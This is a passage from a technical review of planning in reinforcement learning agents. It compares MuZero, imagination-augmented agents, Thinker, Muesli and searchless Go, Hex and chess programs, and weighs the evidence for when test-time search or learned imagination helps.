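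The results in Go and Gomoku are consistent with the idea that averaging limits errors. Pong provides little evidence because the agent plays perfectly with any budget. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors cause the decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, which resembles the slight decline in MuZero's original Atari tests. But they measured the effect of averaging only in the three games with more reliable models, so they have no direct evidence that it fails in the other two. The policy and value function could also be causing the decline, as they did in the Minipacman tests with a perfect simulator.

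Each curve comes from a single agent, and the Atari agents were weak by MuZero's standards. The Ms. Pacman agent scored 4,529 points, less than 2% of the original MuZero's score. A stronger agent with a better model might be able to search a larger tree without playing worse.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies found that the model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead and are larger in unfamiliar situations. They differ on why MuZero plays well despite these errors. He and colleagues stress that the prior keeps the search where the model is reliable, while Guei and colleagues stress that the search tolerates inaccurate states because it averages over them. Both explanations can be true, because the prior determines which errors enter the tree and averaging reduces the random part of those errors.

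He et al. have the stronger evidence that model errors reduce performance, because they replaced the learned model with the true one and kept the rest of the search the same. But their search left out MuZero's value network, so the model had to predict rewards up to 128 steps ahead. In normal play, it only has to be accurate as far as the leaf of the search tree. This probably explains why the true model made a much larger difference in their tests than in those of Hamrick et al., who kept the value network. The loss in Lunar Lander is therefore a poor estimate of how much model errors reduce an ordinary MuZero agent's performance.

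Guei and colleagues tested something closer to normal play, but did not compare the learned model with a true one. They say that planning corrects the model's errors, but the rising strength in Go and Gomoku shows only that a larger search helps more than those errors hurt. An agent searching with the real rules, as AlphaZero does, might have gained even more. MuZero played Go about as well as AlphaZero in its own tests, which suggests that the loss from model errors is small in that game.

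Neither study shows whether a board-game model could support search without the prior. Guei and colleagues always used the trained prior, and He and colleagues tested no board games. Running the Go agent with a uniform prior and its usual value network would show whether Go's more accurate model makes the prior less necessary, or whether that model, too, is reliable only near the moves the agent tends to play.

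If the prior is necessary, test-time search has limited scope in a trained agent. It can correct the ranking of actions to which the policy already gives a reasonable probability, but it seldom examines the rest, for which the model's predictions are least accurate. The set of likely actions also shrinks as training continues. Even a perfect model wouldn't remove this limit if the same prior guided the search, which may be one reason the simulator helped so little in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tested.

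## Imagination-augmented agents and inaccurate rollouts

MuZero's search combines predicted rewards and values by a fixed formula, however unreliable the predictions are. It avoids the model's worst errors mainly because the policy prior keeps the search near familiar moves. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) dealt with model errors differently. Their agent also runs a learned model forward before each move, but it uses a neural network trained on the game's rewards to determine how the predictions affect the move. They call these forward runs imagination, and the agent an imagination-augmented agent, or I2A.

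### From rollouts to a move

The I2A's model takes the current frame and an action and predicts the reward and the next frame. MuZero's model predicts a hidden state instead of a frame. Weber and colleagues trained the I2A's model on games played by a partly trained model-free agent, because a random player rarely earns any reward. They then froze the model's weights.

Before each move, the agent runs one rollout for every available action. Each rollout starts with its own action, and a small network called the rollout policy chooses the actions that follow. The rollout policy learns by distillation, which means that it learns to imitate the full agent. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ the rollout policy and $o$ the current frame, training adds the term

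$$-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,\log\hat\pi(a\mid o)$$

to the loss. For a given $\pi$, this term is smallest when the two policies agree, so the rollouts come to resemble what the agent would really do next. The imitation is imperfect, which adds some variety.

The rollout encoder then turns each rollout into features. A convolutional network processes each predicted frame, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory) reads the frames and predicted rewards from the last step back to the first. This mimics how a planner passes values back from later states to earlier ones, although Weber and colleagues found that the order made little difference. In Sokoban, the encoder's output for each rollout is a list of 512 numbers.

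An aggregator places these lists end to end, which gives 2,560 numbers for Sokoban's five actions. Meanwhile a separate model-free path, another convolutional network, processes only the real frame. The final layers $F$ receive both results and compute the policy and the value:

$$e_i=\mathcal{E}(\hat{\mathcal{T}}_i),\qquad c_{\text{im}}=[e_1,\dots,e_n],\qquad (\pi,V)=F(c_{\text{im}},c_{\text{mf}})$$

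Here $\hat{\mathcal{T}}_i$ is the rollout for action $i$, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder and $c_{\text{mf}}$ the output of the model-free path. Training on the game's rewards adjusts the encoder, the model-free path and the final layers together. If the rollouts are useless, the final layers can learn to ignore them, which leaves an ordinary model-free agent.

### Adding up predicted rewards

A simpler planner would use the same rollouts to compute a score for each action $a$,

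$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t^a+V(x_T^a)$$

where $r_t^a$ are the predicted rewards and $x_T^a$ is the last predicted frame. It would then favour the action with the highest score. Apart from the discount, a reward predicted five steps ahead counts as much as one predicted for the next step, even if the later prediction is nearly always wrong.

An invented example shows the cost. Suppose the true rewards over the next four steps vary independently with a variance of 1, and the model's predictions add random errors with variances of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8. The sum of the predictions then misses the true total by a mean squared error of 10.6. Ignoring the model and always guessing the average total gives an error of 4, so the sum is worse than no model at all. The best weight for each prediction is

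$$w_k=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of its error. The weights are 0.91, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.11, and they reduce the error to about 2. An encoder could learn something close to these weights from the game's rewards, without anyone telling it how accurate the model is.

An encoder can also use information that a sum of rewards leaves out. A five-step Sokoban rollout that ends with a box stuck against a wall may contain no unusual reward, but its last frame shows that the puzzle can no longer be solved.

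### Results in Sokoban

Weber and colleagues generated a new four-box level for each episode, so the agents couldn't memorise solutions. With five-step rollouts, the I2A solved 85% of levels. A standard model-free agent solved less than 60%, and a version with slightly more parameters than the I2A solved 70%. Pretraining the model took fewer than 100 million frames. Even counting those frames, the I2A was ahead of the baselines after about 300 million.

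A larger network doesn't account for the whole difference, but the I2A's unusual structure or extra computation per move might. The copy-model agent controls for both. It is an I2A whose environment model returns the current frame at every step, so it has the same trainable parameters and does the same amount of processing but receives no predictions. It did far worse than the I2A.

Longer rollouts also helped. Agents with three-step rollouts learned faster and scored clearly higher than agents with one-step rollouts, and five steps were better than three. With 15 steps the agent solved more than 90% of levels, though it ran much more slowly and the gain per extra step was smaller. The best agents take about 50 moves to solve a level, so a five-step rollout covers only about a tenth of a solution. Weber and colleagues suggest this is enough to reveal many of the pushes the agent can't undo.

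Another control removed the model's reward predictions and kept only its predicted frames. This agent learned more slowly and was clearly worse at first, but after three billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels, more than the standard agent ever solved with the same amount of training. A planner that ranks actions by predicted reward would have lost much of its input, but the encoder could still learn from the frames.

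Weber and colleagues then tested agents trained on four boxes on levels with one to seven.

| Boxes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2A, levels solved | 99.5% | 97% | 92% | 87% | 77% | 66% | 53% |
| Standard agent, levels solved | 97% | 87% | 72% | 60% | 47% | 32% | 23% |

With seven boxes, the I2A still solved more than half the levels, nearly as many as the standard agent solved with the four boxes it had trained on. The I2A's lead grew from 27 percentage points at four boxes to 34 at six. The model's predictions presumably stay useful with more boxes because a push works the same way however many there are. But the I2A already played better at four boxes, so part of its lead on harder levels may come from better training rather than from looking ahead while playing them.

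In one further experiment, Weber and colleagues did add planning to a trained agent. They let an I2A play whole levels inside its model, which was nearly perfect in Sokoban, and carry out the moves in the real game if they had solved the level in the model. With up to ten attempts per level, the share of levels solved rose from 87% to 95%. The agent solved only 83% on its first imagined attempt, compared with 87% in the real game, so even a model that looked perfect to the eye made it fail a few more levels.

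The trained agent also needed far fewer model calls than a conventional search. To solve 87% of levels, an I2A made about 1,400 calls per level, while MCTS with a perfect model and a learned value function made about 25,000. To solve 95%, the I2A with repeated attempts needed about 4,000, and MCTS needed about 100,000. These counts measure efficiency only during play, because they exclude the training in which the I2A learned which moves are worth examining.

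### A visibly flawed model

Because the accurate Sokoban model exposed the encoder to few errors, Weber and colleagues trained a second model with fewer parameters. Its errors accumulated over five steps, and sprites (the small images of boxes and of the player) disappeared or appeared twice. A new I2A trained with this model did about as well as the one with the accurate model, and even finished slightly ahead. They attributed the small lead to random initialisation but couldn't rule out that the errors acted as regularisation (noise that keeps a network from relying too much on details of its input).

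A comparison agent without an encoder used a form of Monte Carlo search. It scored each action by the sum of the predicted rewards and the value of the last frame, then sampled an action with probabilities set by these scores and a learned temperature. With the accurate model it did about as well as the standard model-free agent, but its performance collapsed with the flawed model.

Weber and colleagues conclude that the I2A learns to use the early part of a rollout and ignore the later part, where errors have accumulated. This fits the scores, but the scores are their only evidence, since they didn't examine how strongly the encoder responds to each step. A direct test would replace the last frames of a trained agent's rollouts with noise and count how often its chosen move changes.

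Ignoring late steps may also not be the whole explanation. Weber and colleagues gave the Monte Carlo agent the rollout length that worked best with each model, from one to five steps. If late errors were the only problem, short rollouts should have prevented the collapse. But the Monte Carlo agent also has to estimate the value of its last predicted frame, however short the rollout. If a box is missing from that frame, the value function has to rate a board that can't occur in the game. An encoder that reads the whole rollout may learn to recognise such frames or use only their reliable parts.

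The Monte Carlo agent also lacked the model-free path and had a much simpler final layer. The I2A could have coped with the flawed model partly by relying on the real frame. That can't explain all of its score, since the standard agent and the copy-model agent, which had only real frames, did much worse, so the flawed rollouts must still have contained useful information. The experiment can't separate the encoder's contribution from that of the model-free path. Each Monte Carlo curve also comes from a single agent, while the other learning curves average the best three. The collapse is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

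### Imagination and extra computation in MiniPacman

Weber and colleagues designed MiniPacman, the small maze game that Hamrick and colleagues later used, to give agents different tasks in the same maze. All five tasks used the same model, which predicted the next frame and events such as eating a ghost. Each task assigned its own rewards to those events.

In Regular, the player earns points for food, power pills and ghosts. In Avoid, it earns a little for every step it survives and loses points for anything it eats. In Hunt and Ambush, it earns 10 points for each ghost it eats and loses 20 if a ghost catches it. In Rush, it earns 10 points for each power pill. The table gives scores after 300 million steps and splits the I2A's lead over the standard agent into two parts. The copy-model agent's lead over the standard agent measures the effect of the larger structure and extra computation,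 and the I2A's lead over the copy-model agent measures the effect of the predictions.

| Task | Standard | Copy-model | I2A | Gain from structure and computation | Gain from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 192 | 919 | 859 | 727 | −60 |
| Avoid | −16 | 3 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| Hunt | −35 | 33 | 334 | 68 | 301 |
| Ambush | −40 | −30 | 294 | 10 | 324 |
| Rush | 1.3 | 178 | 214 | 177 | 36 |

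In Regular, the I2A scored more than four times as high as the standard agent, but the copy-model agent did slightly better than the I2A without any predictions, so the improvement came from the larger network and extra processing. These also account for most of the gain in Rush. In Hunt and Ambush, they contributed little, and most of the gain came from the predictions.

Hunt and Ambush require timing. A power pill lets the player eat ghosts for 19 steps, and the ghosts flee while it lasts, so the player should take the pill when a ghost is close enough to catch. A model can predict the outcome of a chase because the ghosts follow fixed rules in this version of the game and a shrinking bar on the screen shows how much time remains. The Ms. Pacman agents in the study by Hamrick and colleagues did not have this bar.

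Rewards are also rare in these two tasks. Weber and colleagues suggest that the I2A explored them more effectively because its model could predict rewards that the agent had seldom received. The gains of 301 and 324 points may therefore come partly from better experience during training.

### Retrained controls and finished agents

The copy-model agent trained without predictions from the start, so its score shows how well an agent can learn to play without them, not what would happen if someone switched off imagination in a finished I2A. The final layers of a finished I2A were trained on informative rollouts. If the model instead returned copies of the current frame, those layers would receive encodings of rollouts in which no action changes anything, and the agent might play badly even in Regular, where an agent trained without predictions does very well.

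Switching off search in MuZero lowered its success rate in Sokoban from 97% to 85%. This is a fairer test because the raw policy has learned to play on its own. The I2A contains a similar network, the rollout policy, which learns to imitate the full agent using only the real frame, but Weber and colleagues didn't report how well it plays. Comparing its score with the full agent's would have been the closest equivalent to the MuZero test, although a low score could also mean that the network is too small to imitate the agent well.

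Retraining without rollouts and switching them off after training can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. An agent whose performance drops sharply when its rollouts are switched off depends on them, even if another agent trained without them performs nearly as well.

### Choosing which futures to imagine

The I2A learns to interpret its rollouts, but its rollout policy only imitates the agent's own policy. In *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) asked whether an agent could also learn which rollouts to run. They used Ms. Pacman, where predicting every frame made an I2A too slow to train. Their models instead predict compact states and cover 12 game frames per step, so a four-step rollout extends 48 frames ahead.

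Buesing and colleagues compared three kinds of rollout policy. One chose actions at random and one imitated the agent, as in the original I2A. The third learned to query the model by choosing actions whose predicted results helped the agent earn reward. To train it, they passed the gradient of the agent's training objective back through the whole rollout. The gradient can't pass through a sampled action, because a choice between left and right can't change by a small amount, so they fed the model the action probabilities instead. They had trained the model only on definite actions, so a blend such as 60% left and 40% right could lead to poor predictions. They also tried a penalty that pushes the probabilities towards a single action.

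Random rollouts were a strong baseline. Rollouts that imitated the agent gave better results, and learning to query was slightly better still. Most of the benefit seems to come from having predictions at all, and a smaller part from choosing them well. Random rollouts did poorly in Breakout, where He and colleagues used them to estimate values in MuZero's search. One likely reason for the difference is that an encoder doesn't need a good value estimate from a rollout, because the predicted states can still contain information about where the ghosts are heading.

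Two controls are evidence that the predictions matter. An I2A whose rollouts only repeated the current state did substantially worse than one with a working model, and an I2A with an untrained model did even worse. Both control agents were retrained, like the copy-model agent of Weber and colleagues.

Buesing and colleagues trained deterministic models, which predict one next state, and stochastic models, which can produce several possible futures. The stochastic models predicted held-out Ms. Pacman games more accurately, but agents that used the deterministic models scored much higher. Buesing and colleagues suggest that five random rollouts give the agent noisy features, which change from one move to the next even when the situation is the same. An encoder may cope better with errors that follow a pattern than with random variation, which would also be consistent with the I2A's success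 with the flawed Sokoban model.

In another variant, the modulation agent, training on reward adjusts the probabilities of the model's imagined outcomes as well as the actions. This training could make the model wrong about how often things happen in ways that help the agent. For example, the agent might learn to imagine ghosts that are more dangerous than the real ones and so play more safely.

An agent can also learn how much to imagine. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Imagination-based Planner, which can take a varying number of imagined steps before each real action. It can extend a sequence, try another action or return to an earlier imagined state. Its training objective penalizes computation, so it can learn to stop when another imagined step would help too little to justify the extra computation.

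### Thinker, with and without its planning steps

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) applied learned planning to Sokoban and the Atari games. Its agent takes 19 imagined steps before each real move. At each imagined step, it chooses an action to try in the learned model and whether to return to the game's current position. It must return after five steps in a row. The agent learns to make these choices by ordinary reinforcement learning, with reward only from the real game.

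The model also supplies a base policy and a value estimate for each imagined state. The base policy learns to imitate the full agent's moves, so it can play without any imagined steps, like MuZero's raw policy. Chung and colleagues could therefore test a trained agent with less planning or none. In Sokoban, they found that planning still improved performance significantly at the end of training.

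For Atari, they also trained an agent with the same learning algorithm but no model. The scores are human-normalised and cover 57 games.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a model | 102% | 514% |
| Thinker's base policy, no planning in play | 160% | 807% |
| Thinker with planning | 261% | 1,372% |

Of the 159 points between the lowest and highest medians, 101 appear only when the agent plans during play. That is about 64%, compared with about 18% for MuZero in the study by Hamrick and colleagues. The baselines differ because MuZero's simplest variant still used one-step search in training. Differences between medians also don't add up exactly across games. Training length may matter too. Chung and colleagues used 200 million frames per game and point out that MuZero used 20 billion, which gives a policy much more time to learn from the results of planning.

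Planning helped most in shooting games with fast-moving objects. In Chopper Command, the base policy scored 43,691 and the planning agent 843,973. In Seaquest, the scores were 32,993 and 432,855. Planning made practically no difference in Bank Heist and Hero. Chung and colleagues attribute such results to single actions having little effect in some games, so that a five-action plan covers hardly any of what matters.

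In Ms. Pacman, the two kinds of ablation give conflicting results. The base policy scored 2,685 and the planning agent 4,206, so switching off planning lowered the finished agent's score by more than a third. But the agent trained without a model scored 7,118. In Asterix, planning lowered the finished agent's score from 238,993 to 85,254, and the agent trained without a model again did best. Most games had one training run per agent, so the results for any single game are uncertain.

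A retrained control can mislead, as another experiment by Chung and colleagues shows. They trained a Sokoban agent that received the base policy and value estimate but took no imagined steps. It did worse than the agent without a model, which would suggest that an agent needs at least one imagined step just to make up for some harm. Chung and colleagues suspect that the value estimate was so informative that the agent neglected the board. When they hid these extra inputs 20% of the time, performance recovered to the level of the agent without a model. The control therefore scored poorly because of how it learned from its inputs, not because it lacked planning.

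The content of the imagined steps also mattered. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined actions with random ones and retrained the agent, its performance in Sokoban dropped significantly. Random rollouts had worked well for Buesing and colleagues in Ms. Pacman, but random moves in Sokoban seldom push a box to a useful position.

The trained agent developed its own way of searching. It tended to follow one line of play for several steps and go back if the line turned out badly, for example after a push that made the level unsolvable. MCTS instead returns to the current position after adding each new state. With the same learned model, MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to match Thinker's performance with 19 imagined steps.

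Thinker is also designed to handle inaccurate predictions. One network predicts future frames and rewards, and another uses these frames, the current real frame and the planned actions to predict the policy and value. If the predicted frames are poor, the second network can learn to ignore them and rely on its other inputs. Chung and colleagues found that using two separate networks and training the model to predict frames were both critical in Sokoban. They did not test the agent with a deliberately damaged model.

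### Replacing imagined frames in a finished agent

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports a test that replaces the imagined frames after training. Its agent, Agima, is a single large network that generates both text and images. It proposes a move, generates a picture of the result and uses it to choose the next move. In the main test, it plans five moves this way and carries out all five before it sees the real board again. The Sokoban agent trained on two-box levels and played four-box levels.

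The researchers kept the weights fixed and replaced the generated pictures with grey images, copies of the last real frame, or the true frames that the proposed moves would produce. They also trained a separate agent to plan five moves without pictures. The last row of the table comes from another test, in which Agima saw the real board after every move. The table shows success rates. Maze2D is a navigation task, and in PushT the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target.

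| Frames available while choosing moves | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze2D | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Copies of the last real frame | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True future frames | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |
| None, separately trained agent | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |
| Real board after every move | 47% | 84% | 62% | 42% |

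Weber and colleagues also copied the last real frame as a control, but here the control is applied to an agent that was already trained. In Maze2D, Agima's success rate fell to 8%, while the agent trained without pictures reached 23%. Nearly half of the apparent drop in success from removing the pictures therefore came from giving a trained network input it had never learned to handle. In the other tasks, the two methods give similar results because neither agent could do much without pictures.

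Replacing imagined frames with true ones raised Agima's success rate by only three points in Sokoban but by 44 in Pacman. Learning to use imagined frames did not protect Agima from model errors in Pacman, where the frames have to show how the ghost will respond to each move. Weber and colleagues found no loss from a flawed model in Sokoban, but their agent saw the real board before every move, so the model's errors could build up only within a rollout. Agima has to act on its fourth and fifth predictions without checking them.

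The last row of the table suggests that Agima's pictures mostly make up for missing observations. When Agima is given the real board after every move, it chooses each move before generating a picture of the result, so its predictions can't influence that choice. It still did about as well as with true future frames. The collapse with grey images therefore shows that Agima needs the positions of the pieces after each move, which an agent can need without comparing different futures.

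Another experiment did test whether comparing plans helps, using a version of Agima trained on the same puzzles to imagine two complete plans and choose between them. On two-box Sokoban levels with pushes that lead to hidden dead ends, the share solved rose from 22% with one plan to 60% with two. It rose from 39% to 48% on three-box levels and fell from 27% to 24% on four-box levels. Each figure comes from 100 levels, so the last two changes could be due to chance. In Pacman levels where going for the nearest food first is fatal, comparing plans helped at every maze size and amount of food tested, in one case raising the share solved from 22% to 54%.

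Further training with reward only for solving the puzzle taught Agima when to make a second plan. Before this training, it made one 83% of the time on three-box levels with dead ends, often after a first plan that it expected to succeed. Afterwards it did so 22% of the time, and only when it predicted that the first plan would fail. The researchers carried out these rejected plans from the original position, and on each of four sets of test levels, between 95.5% and 100% of them failed. This check covers only plans that Agima rejected, so it does not measure how often the agent accepted a plan because its pictures wrongly showed the puzzle solved.

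## Replacing test-time search with more training

MuZero searches during play. Other researchers have trained agents that never search, or compared a strong network playing without search to a weaker one that searches. In Atari, agents that never search have matched MuZero. In Go and chess, trained networks are very strong without search but still play much better with it.

### Muesli's policy update

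In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) kept a learned model like MuZero's but dropped the tree search. Their agent, also called Muesli, samples every action from its policy network in both training and evaluation. It uses the model only to compute policy updates.

Muesli rates each action $a$ in a state $s$ by one-step lookahead, using the model's predicted reward $\hat r$ and next value $\hat v$:

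$$\hat q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat v(s,a)$$

Subtracting the value of the current state gives the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average. Muesli divides the advantages by their typical size, so that the same settings work in games with very different scores. With $A(a)$ for the result, the policy target is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(A(a),-1,1)\big)$$

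where $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ comes mainly from a slowly updated copy of the policy network, and clipping replaces any advantage above 1 or below −1 with that limit. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a)+\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{target}},\pi]$$

The first term raises the probability of actions with high advantages. Muesli estimates this term from the rewards the agent received over several steps and the model's estimates. The second term pulls the policy towards the target.

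In the earlier two-action example, the raw policy gives the better action a probability of 0.3, and the two actions are worth 0.45 and 0.9. If the typical size of an advantage is 0.2, the scaled advantages are −0.68 and 1.58, and clipping reduces the second to 1. Muesli's target gives the better action a probability of 0.70, using one model prediction per action. MuZero's search raised that probability to only 0.58 after twelve simulations.

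Clipping also limits the effect of overestimated values. An action with a prior of 0.01 can get a target of at most 0.07, however large the error. Breadth-first search has no such limit, so a few overestimated values were enough to ruin its performance in Sokoban.

Learning to predict also helps Muesli by shaping the features that the policy uses, because the model and the policy network share layers. Hessel and colleagues trained the model to predict five steps ahead, although the policy update looks only one step ahead. Scores fell when they trained it to predict only one step, and fell further when they kept the five steps but stopped training the model to predict future policies. Replacing the separate reward and value predictions with a direct estimate of each action's return made little difference, so much of the model's benefit seems to come from better features rather than the lookahead.

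### Muesli and MuZero in Atari

Hessel and colleagues compared Muesli with MuZero Reanalyze on 57 Atari games. Both agents had similar networks and played 200 million frames per game. The games repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one, so outcomes were partly random. The scores are human-normalised, with standard errors from two runs.

| Agent | Share of training data from replay | Median | Mean |
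|---|---|---|---|
| Muesli | 80% | 755% ± 27 | 2,253% ± 120 |
| Muesli | 95% | 1,041% ± 40 | 2,524% ± 104 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 95% | 1,047% ± 40 | 2,971% ± 115 |

The medians are nearly equal, but MuZero's mean is 447 points higher. Asterix, Chopper Command and James Bond add 314 points to MuZero's lead, and games in which Muesli did better offset part of this. In Chopper Command, MuZero averaged 494,578 with a standard error of 488,588, so one of its two runs must have scored about 983,000 and the other about 6,000. A single lucky run may account for much of the 105 points the game contributes. MuZero's lead in Asterix (918,628 against 316,210) is more reliable.

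The first two rows show that four times as much training on the same amount of play raised Muesli's median by 286 points, without any search. An agent trains on each frame about five times on average with 80% replay, and about 20 times with 95%.

Hessel and colleagues also let Muesli choose its actions from $\pi_{\text{target}}$, which means looking one step ahead before each action. This made no significant difference to the score. Choosing actions from the estimated returns alone, without the prior, was substantially worse. They didn't test a deeper search with a trained Muesli agent in Atari, so a deeper search might still have helped.

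With a smaller network, Muesli beat an agent that used MCTS for both learning and acting. Limiting the depth of that agent's search improved its score, which suggests that its model was too inaccurate for a deep search. A fair comparison therefore depends on network size, and may also depend on training length. MuZero scored 79,319 in Ms. Pacman in this comparison, about a third of its score after 20 billion frames in the original study, and Muesli's result doesn't show which agent would be ahead after that much training.

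### Muesli in 9×9 Go

Muesli learned 9×9 Go entirely from self-play and, without search, won about 75% of its games against Pachi, which used 10,000 simulations per move. Hessel and colleagues believed it was the first system to reach that level from self-play without deep search. Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents won 40% of their games against Pachi using only the raw policy, but the two studies trained their agents differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

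An agent that used MCTS in both training and play, with 150 simulations per move, was still stronger than Muesli. Hessel and colleagues closed part of the gap by adding MCTS to Muesli only at evaluation. Muesli's networks had never trained on search results, so this is another case of test-time search helping a policy that had not learned from it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from training, where full search gave the other agent better policy targets than Muesli's one-step lookahead.

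### An update rule that a computer discovered

Muesli's designers worked out its update rule by hand. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a computer to find one. A separate meta-network supplies the targets for an agent's policy and for several extra predictions whose meaning the researchers left open. They trained the meta-network across many agents and games, adjusting it so that agents trained on its targets earned more reward.

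The resulting rule outperformed existing rules, including MuZero's, on the Atari benchmark. Agents trained with the new rule sample actions from their policy networks at test time and do not search. Oh and colleagues found that some of the agents' extra predictions capture upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the policy will be some steps later. The agents may therefore use information about the future without comparing imagined sequences of actions.

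The Atari score needs some caution because the researchers developed the rule on those same games. The compute for training one agent with the rule also excludes the compute needed to discover it. But discovering the rule didn't involve searching through future game states, so the result strengthens the case that Atari agents can do without such a search.

### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

The result is very different in full-size Go. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play in which MCTS chose every move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo with five seconds per move, and its raw network, which always played its most probable move, at 3,055.

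The raw network was close in strength to AlphaGo Fan, which used search, had a rating of 3,144 and beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Training had therefore nearly replaced the search of an earlier program. But the raw network was rated 2,130 points below the full program, which implies that it would win roughly one game in 200,000 against it. The exact odds mean little, because ratings so far apart depend on games against opponents in between, but the gap is large enough to show that the full program needed search to reach its strength.

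### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much more training would make up for a missing search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect their own sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at various stages of training. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could rate every agent relative to perfect play.

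All the agents trained with a search of 64 nodes per move. Jones then evaluated snapshots trained on the 9×9 board with searches of between one node, which amounts to playing the raw policy, and 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a later analysis of the same data, points out that because the search in training never changed, any differences among one snapshot's results come entirely from test-time search.

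Jones found that an agent with ten times as much training compute needs only about one fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. If $C$ is the training compute and $n$ the test-time compute per move, two agents of equal strength satisfy

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1}=\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{\log_{10}15}\approx\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1.18}$$

The relation holds until the search is down to a single node, after which there is nothing left to save.

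Suppose an agent trains with $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and searches 225 nodes per move. The table shows two others that should be equally strong. It assumes all three use a network with two layers of 512 neurons, which Jones found large enough for perfect play and which takes about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. The last column gives the number of moves an agent must play before its reduction in search operations equals its additional training operations, compared with the row above.

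| Training compute | Nodes per move | Operations per move | Moves to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 225 | 113 million | |
| $10^{16}$ | 15 | 7.5 million | 86 million |
| $10^{17}$ | 1 | 0.5 million | 13 billion |

Ten times the training lets the agent divide its search by 15, but the extra training takes far more computation than the agent saves on each move. The first tenfold increase adds $9\times10^{15}$ operations to training and saves only 105 million per move. A player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so the agent would have to play about two million games before the savings matched the extra training. The last increase removes just 14 nodes per move and would take 150 times as many games.

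Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, since search had seemed to him to need much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet. This is also why replacing search with training is worthwhile only for an agent that will play a lot or has very little time per move.

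More training in this experiment also means more search, because the agents searched 64 nodes for every move of self-play. The exchange rate is therefore for moving search from play into training. It doesn't show that an agent could become as strong without any search, which was the goal of Muesli.

### From Hex to Go

Jones found that ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo until an agent approaches perfect play. By his exchange rate between training and search, 15 times as much test-time search should add about the same, or roughly 130 Elo per doubling. This is surprisingly close to MuZero's gain of about 110 Elo per doubling of thinking time in full-size Go, given how different the games are.

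If training in Go also followed the Hex figure, AlphaGo Zero's raw network would need about 18,000 times as much training compute to make up the 2,130 points, but the real requirement could be very different. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero in the smaller games Connect Four and Pentago, and warns that its trends may not hold in Go, chess and shogi, which have far more positions and possible moves. It also notes that AlphaGo Zero improved very little late in training. Training the same network for longer would probably not have closed the gap, and a much larger network would have needed more compute for each evaluation.

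Small Hex boards are also unusually favourable to the raw policy. An agent can learn to play perfectly on a 9×9 board in about three hours on one graphics card, and search can't improve on a raw policy that already plays perfectly. In Go and chess, no network's raw policy is close to perfect, so search can keep finding better moves however much the network improves.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network without self-play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the probability of winning after every legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took about 24 years of computation. A transformer (the type of network behind large language models) with 270 million parameters then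 learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The network's rating was 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that the two groups of players have different rating scales and that the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. The network can't have reached this level by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

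Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, with and without search. The value-only versions use their value networks to choose moves, without searching a tree.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

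On the same scale, the transformer was rated 2,299 and the Stockfish setting that had labelled its data was rated 2,711. At these ratings, the transformer would be expected to score about 9% against that Stockfish setting and 27% against AlphaZero with search. But it solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Puzzles test whether a program finds a short winning sequence, while the result of a full game also depends on avoiding mistakes throughout, so the puzzle score alone would make search look unnecessary.

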